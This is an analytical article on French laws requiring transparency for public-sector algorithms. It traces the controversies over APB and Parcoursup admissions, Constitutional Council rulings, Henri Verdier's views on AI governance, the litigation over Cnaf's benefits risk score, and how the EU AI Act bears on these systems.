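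The complaint about automated decisions concerned only open courses, since people ranked the applicants for selective ones. Universities had no control over APB's ranking for open courses, and when a candidate objected, nobody at the ministry reviewed the case. CNIL therefore required human intervention that could take account of what the candidate had to say. Publishing all of APB's code would not have met this requirement.

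CNIL's notice came two days before the Digital Republic law began requiring explicit mention of algorithms. CNIL could instead rely on the right to information in article 39 of the 1978 act. The ministry had been ignoring a duty almost forty years old, so the novelty of the 2016 rules cannot explain APB's secrecy.

### Was the algorithm the problem?

Many of those who knew APB best thought the public was wrong to blame the software. The student federation FAGE told the hearing that APB was a symptom of the lack of places. Koehret counted 808,000 candidates for 654,000 places in 2017. Villani argued in *Le Monde* that the state, not the software, had malfunctioned, and the Cour des comptes blamed the ministry's choices rather than an inherent defect in the tool.

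This is partly true, since neither a different matching method nor publishing the code would have created more places. But Koehret's totals exaggerate the general shortage, because many candidates drop out or fail their exams. By 14 July 2017 only about 642,000 were still registered, fewer than the number of places he counted. The pressure was on particular courses in particular cities. Villani and Longuet reported that enrolments in the open courses under strain had risen by nearly 50% between 2012 and 2016.

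But a shortage doesn't explain why APB turned away some people rather than others. The best example of a rule that the shortage doesn't explain is the use of candidates' preferences to rank them. Julien Grenet, an economist who studies school admissions, told the hearing that this had destroyed the good properties of the matching algorithm. When asked why nobody had noticed, Koehret replied that his team had. The university presidents' conference had wanted priority for candidates who listed a course first, and the ministry agreed because the education code mentioned preferences. The technicians warned that this was a mistake because the matching already took preferences into account, but the ministry overruled them.

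The objection is right that this was a policy choice, but it was also a fault in the algorithm, and secrecy helped it go unnoticed. Economists had understood the flaw for years and would probably have spotted the rule quickly if the ministry had published it. Candidates could at least have ordered their lists with the rule in mind. Villani, who knew the mathematics well, said he learned of the decision only during the hearing. By then the government had decided to abandon APB.

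### Parcoursup and the published code

Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. Candidates list up to ten courses without ranking them. University committees now rank applicants when places are short, even for open courses, so there is no lottery. From 22 May that year the platform sent out offers every day, and candidates chose among them as they arrived. Grenet and other economists feared long waits. Claire Mathieu, one of two computer scientists who worked on the new system, replied that it still relies on Gale and Shapley's method but asks candidates for their preferences as needed instead of in advance.

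Villani also told colleagues that source code alone was not enough for transparency, and that the state should release the specification and the abstract algorithm with it. His amendment made this compulsory for Parcoursup within six months of the new law, which the president signed on 8 March 2018.

OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2018), the record of a follow-up hearing that November, describes a release very different from the envelope of 2016. The ministry published the core of the code in May, a week before it went into service, under an open-source licence. The files included comments in French, tests that outsiders could run, and a document that explained the algorithms through examples. Mathieu's colleague Hugo Gimbert reported about 200 messages on the code-sharing site, about fifteen copies made by other programmers, and about twenty proposed changes. The team accepted a few that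 improved the presentation without changing the algorithm. In Etalab's terms, the ministry had completed the first two stages and made a modest start on the third.

At the hearing on 22 November, more than two months after the specification was due, the minister's chief of staff said it would be online that day or the next.

The more serious gap was that the published code did not show how universities ranked candidates. The program takes each course's ranking as given and adjusts it for quotas. If a course must make at least 20% of its offers to scholarship holders, for example, the program moves some of them up so that they make up at least two of the first ten candidates. Mathieu told the hearing that the universities' ranking methods lay outside her assignment.

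### The committees' criteria

APB's ranking of applicants for open courses had caused the scandal. Parcoursup moved this ranking from the central software to thousands of committees. Emmanuel Roux, president of the University of Nîmes, told OPECST that each committee chose settings for a decision aid that sorted the files into a provisional order. Its members, he said, then revised the order using material the tool could not weigh, such as letters of motivation. Roux compared this process with the work of an exam board, whose deliberations are confidential.

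The law of March 2018 treats a university as having met its duties to explain and publish its algorithms under the Digital Republic law if it tells candidates that they may ask for the criteria used on their own application and the educational reasons for the decision. The platform also listed each course's general criteria in advance. But people other than the candidates could not find out how much weight a committee's tool gave to mathematics marks or to an applicant's school.

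The exam board comparison is sound for the discussion of individual files, but much less convincing for the tool's settings. A committee fixes these before it discusses anyone, and they amount to the kind of scoring grid that the 2016 law was meant to expose. Roux was reassured that there had been fewer than ten lawsuits and almost no requests for reasons. This may mean that applicants were satisfied, or that few knew they could ask or saw any point in asking after term had begun.

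UNEF, a national students' union, took the question to the Constitutional Council, which ruled on 3 April 2020 in decision 2020-834 QPC. The Council held for the first time that article 15 of the 1789 Declaration guarantees a right of access to administrative documents. Parliament may limit that right in the general interest if the limits are proportionate. The Council accepted that protecting the committees' deliberations was in the general interest, and it noted that a university can't base its decisions on an algorithm alone. It therefore upheld the restriction for the period when admissions are under way.

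The Constitutional Council found that withholding the criteria from everyone except applicants would be disproportionate once the admissions procedure is over. It upheld the law only on condition that each institution then publish a report stating the criteria it used and, where relevant, how far it used algorithms to apply them. The ruling does not require universities to publish their tools' settings or code, so future applicants can learn that a course considered mathematics marks without learning how much those marks counted.

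## Verdier's later arguments on AI, and how the law has worked

Verdier left DINSIC in 2018, the year Parcoursup opened. As ambassador, he then dealt with cybersecurity, internet governance and the power of large technology companies, and he was France's envoy for the global governance of AI at the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. He has since argued often for democratic control of AI, but has said little about the French state's own algorithms. In his main recent statements, he doesn't cite the 2016 law, the tax code or APB, so any link between those and his views on AI is an inference.

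### What Verdier has argued since 2018

On a visit to Ireland as ambassador, Verdier told a reporter that "what is at stake is democracy itself". He thought treating AI only as an existential risk was too simple, and he wanted rules that were "smart and small". To illustrate this, he compared the seven-page Suez Canal agreement with the 7,000-page Channel Tunnel treaty in The Journal's *World needs global regulation to manage Artificial Intelligence spread, French expert says*.

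Verdier made the same comparison under oath on 10 March 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2026), he complained that the EU's AI Act runs to 450 pages and that nobody can explain it any more. He blamed lobbyists, who in his view work more by making everything complicated than by spreading falsehoods. He much preferred the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He said it lets companies choose how to deal with problems such as harassment but requires them to account for the means they use.

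This approach holds a company accountable to a regulator for its general efforts, while the right to explanation gives one person the data and weights behind one decision. A short law of the kind Verdier likes could include both, but he didn't propose combining them at the hearing.

Verdier's 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership, *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, came closer to the concerns of the 2016 law. He named three failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the algorithm that set English A-level grades in 2020, and a Dutch fraud-detection system. Governments had deployed them, he wrote, "without safeguards, without independent oversight, and without effective recourse".

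At least two of these were not AI in the current sense. Robodebt averaged people's yearly income over fortnights and used the result to claim welfare debts, and the A-level algorithm was a statistical formula that used each school's past results. The French law was designed for rules like these. But publishing them would not have been enough. The English exam regulator released its method on the day of the results, and this did not make the grades fairer.

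Verdier proposes involving the people affected before governments sign contracts, because a system is much harder to correct once a government depends on its supplier. This resembles the last of Etalab's five stages for APB, in which everyone with a stake helps govern the system, though he doesn't make the connection. His examples are an AI code of ethics in the Dominican Republic, a bill in Colombia and a national policy in Nigeria. All three were still plans or drafts, so they don't yet show that participation produces better decisions.

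Under the heading "A French legacy", Verdier recalled the partnership's Paris summit of December 2016 and a series of French diplomatic initiatives, but left out the law France had passed two months before the summit. The French Foreign Ministry, which he had served, also leaves it out of *Transparency and accountability* (2026). That paper calls for explainable decisions and for humans to bear the primary liability for damage caused by AI. It cites the data protection act of 1978 as the French precedent.

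### From written rules to learned weights

The Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits), an independent authority that handles complaints against public services, distinguishes two types of algorithm in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024). In the first, a person has written every instruction, as in the income tax program. In the second, people specify the result they want and supply examples, and the program derives the operations.

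An invented example shows how this affects transparency. Suppose a benefits office trains a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on the results of past checks to predict which files contain errors. The model starts every household at −3, then adds 0.8 if its income has changed recently and 0.5 if rent takes a large share of its income. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a probability. The predicted risk is about 5% for a household with neither feature (a total of −3) and about 15% for a household with both (a total of −1.7).

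The program might contain only the formula and an instruction to load the three numbers from another file. Publishing the program without that file would reveal almost nothing about who gets a high score. With the numbers, the office could give a household everything the 2017 decree requires, including the parameters and their weights.

The household still would not know why high rent adds 0.5. A lawyer can trace a rate in the tax program to an article that Parliament passed, but nobody decided on 0.5. The training procedure set it because it best fitted the past checks. If inspectors used to examine poor households more thoroughly, they would have found more errors there, and the model would direct inspectors to those households again. Someone would have to examine the training data and compare the model's errors across groups to discover this, because neither the code nor the weights would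 show it.

Larger models make the decree's wording hard to apply. A neural network may have millions of weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a criterion such as rent. An office could disclose every weight without explaining the decision. It could instead vary one fact at a time and report how the score changes, but the effect of one fact may depend on all the others. The Défenseur des droits warns that even the designers of learning systems can no longer follow the logic of their results.

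Other parts of the law are easy to apply to AI. Whatever model an office uses, it can tell people that it used one, which data about them went in, where the data came from and how much the result influenced the decision.

### The 2018 decision and the nullity rule

In 2018 Parliament allowed administrations to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, provided they used no sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The Constitutional Council upheld this on 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, because of the law's safeguards. A person must be able to appeal to the administration, which can't then rely on the algorithm alone. If secrecy prevents the administration from disclosing how an algorithm works, the algorithm can't be the only basis for a decision.

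Because each case must be explainable in detail, the Council concluded that an algorithm can't be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and validation.

This does not ban machine learning, because most models learn during training and then stay fixed until staff replace them, so they don't revise their own rules while in use. If a fixed model is opaque, the obstacle is the duty to explain. Both limits apply only when the algorithm decides alone.

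The nullity rule of 2020, which voids decisions that lack the explicit mention, has the same restriction. The penalty is severe in principle, but the person who would invoke it is the one the administration failed to tell about the algorithm. An administration that loses can also usually make the decision again with the mention included.

### The family benefits fund's risk score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), the national family benefits fund, gives every recipient a risk score and uses it to choose whom its local offices will check. The score falls largely outside the 2018 safeguards because an inspector carries out the check and the old model, which dated from 2018 and was used until January 2026, did not rewrite its own rules.

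The model was also simple enough to explain. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Soizic Pénicaud* (2026), Pénicaud, a co-founder of the algorithm observatory Odap, says the score is a simple logistic regression. She was speaking to the same parliamentary inquiry a week after Verdier. Cnaf could have listed the criteria and weights, but for years it refused to release the version in use. Campaigners obtained older versions in 2023 and reported that low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood raised a household's score.

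In 2024 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, and 14 other claimants asked the Conseil d'État to annul Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the score. Because they are contesting the score itself, publishing the code can't settle the case. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). By then the coalition had obtained an internal Cnaf study from 2025 that, according to the coalition, recognised discriminatory effects. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

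Cnaf published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out in reply. The claimants also wanted the 2018 model, which Cnaf was using when it made the contested decision. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that they had requested it on 28 January and had received no answer by the time of their next brief. A household that Cnaf checked in 2024 would also need that older version to understand why it was checked.

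The usual argument for secrecy is that people who know the criteria can avoid a check. This has some merit for information that people report themselves, but few would move house or give up a job to lower a risk score. Cnaf also published the new model, which suggests that it thought the danger manageable.

The replacement is harder to explain to an individual. In the minutes of its ethics committee's October 2025 meeting, Cnaf (2025) described two models that would run side by side from January 2026 to March 2027. Only one accounts for Cnaf's new practice of filling in part of each household's quarterly income declaration in advance. Each month's score combines the two, with the newer one gradually counting for more. A full explanation of a score would have to give the weights in both models and how much each model counted that month.

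The minutes also say that households become 2.9 times as likely to be in the group selected for checks if, in at least two declarations, they report an income €150 lower than the amount filled in for them. Cnaf noted that such corrections are rare and mostly wrong, which may justify looking at them. But a household that corrects a real mistake by the administration also becomes more likely to be inspected. Someone who knew this could contest it or at least keep their payslips.

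Cnaf defends the system by citing its results. In April 2026 it reported 29.2 million checks and €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, and presented the new algorithm as more transparent. These totals cover all checks, so they don't show what the score contributed. A better test would be to check some households at random and compare the findings with those from households the score selected.

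Cnaf's own advisers have raised the idea of random checks. The minutes of a November 2025 working group, published by Cnaf (2025), record the view that a debate about them will be hard to avoid. They also record a warning, in line with the EU Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, that a court could treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determines the outcome, even when a person is involved. If a French court agreed, and also found that being selected for a check affects people seriously enough to count as a decision, Cnaf would probably have to meet the 2018 conditions. It could not then keep the workings of the score secret.

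The Conseil d'État appears not to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026. In early 2026, the claimants expected a public hearing that spring, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). In November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate case against the agreements under which police ask for checks on benefit recipients.

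### Compliance from 2018 to 2026

Cnaf is unusually well documented because determined organisations spent years on it, but the wider record is thin. In June 2019 ENA found that administrations had not yet adopted the strengthened rules. In October 2024 the Défenseur des droits was still asking what the principle of transparency meant in practice.

The Défenseur des droits had received few complaints about algorithms. It attributes this to people not seeing that a computer helped to make a decision, so they contest only the result. If administrations omit the notice, few people will know that they have anything to request.

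Pénicaud and two colleagues founded Odap in November 2024. Seventy volunteers compiled the 2025 edition of its inventory, which lists 120 systems. Odap found budget information for only 14 of them, mostly in audit reports and applications for public funds. The law doesn't require administrations to publish these budgets, so the gaps are not in themselves breaches, but they leave outsiders knowing little about what the state has bought.

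Nobody knows how many systems there are, so a true compliance rate is impossible to calculate. Pénicaud told the Assemblée nationale that the Dutch inventory lists 1,384. The French total is surely far above 120, and she said that Odap's list is incomplete. She also pointed out that the Netherlands had recently had another scandal over a predictive system. An inventory therefore doesn't prevent abuse, but it can help journalists and associations know where to look.

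One reason administrations give for withholding information is security. At Pénicaud's hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe recalled that a court had upheld the refusal to publish Parcoursup's algorithm because of possible security flaws, although CADA had favoured release. The ministry published the program's core in 2018, so the dispute presumably concerned other parts. Pénicaud replied that the British government prefers to fix flaws and publish. This is a good answer for offices that have the staff to fix them, but many French offices may not.

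In testimony to the Assemblée nationale about procurement, Verdier said he had seen ministry IT departments with nearly a thousand people and only two developers. In some projects, he said, the state had bought the specifications, help with choosing the supplier, the software and the final tests. He added that the digital directorate may not know about ministries' own chatbots. An administration that has bought everything in this way will struggle to explain an algorithm, because nobody on its staff had to understand it.

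Lack of skill and money doesn't explain every refusal. Cnaf was able to study its own model's effects on different groups, yet it kept the code secret. Pénicaud thinks the reluctance is mainly cultural and that administrations could open many algorithms without serious trouble. She added that the most sensitive systems are often the least public, and that the law provides no penalty for administrations that ignore its transparency rules. The nullity rule comes closest to a penalty, but it doesn't cover any decision in which a person takes part.

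Because there are no penalties, much depends on whether people ask for explanations. In 2026 the campaign group Changer de Cap, a housing foundation and Amnesty International's French foundation endorsed Espace de droits, a website that helps people request them from benefits offices and other social administrations. The site may produce more test cases, but enforcement still depends on the people who have the least time to pursue it.

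### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers some of what the French law leaves out. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to register them in an EU database and assess their effects on fundamental rights. Suppliers must document how they built and tested these systems. These duties suit trained models better than a rule about source code, because they cover the data and the errors. People will also be able to ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision about them. Pénicaud suggested extending the documentation duties to other public algorithms.

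Only part of the Act applies so far. Its bans, including one on some forms of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, as part of its "digital omnibus". Verdier told the inquiry that he had not studied the omnibus closely, but that everyone he had asked was worried about it. Public authorities have until 2030 to bring systems already in service into compliance. Cnaf introduced its new model in January 2026, so the high-risk duties probably don't apply to it yet.

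They may never apply, because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of established methods such as logistic regression from the definition of an AI system. Cnaf could therefore argue that its score isn't AI. The French law avoids this problem because it covers any algorithm.

On 9 June 2026, Open Data France and the FNCCR, a federation of local public service authorities, held a first meeting to gather proposals for a bill updating the 2016 law, according to Le Plus Important's *Nouvelle PPL pour repenser la loi sur la République Numérique (2016)* (2026).
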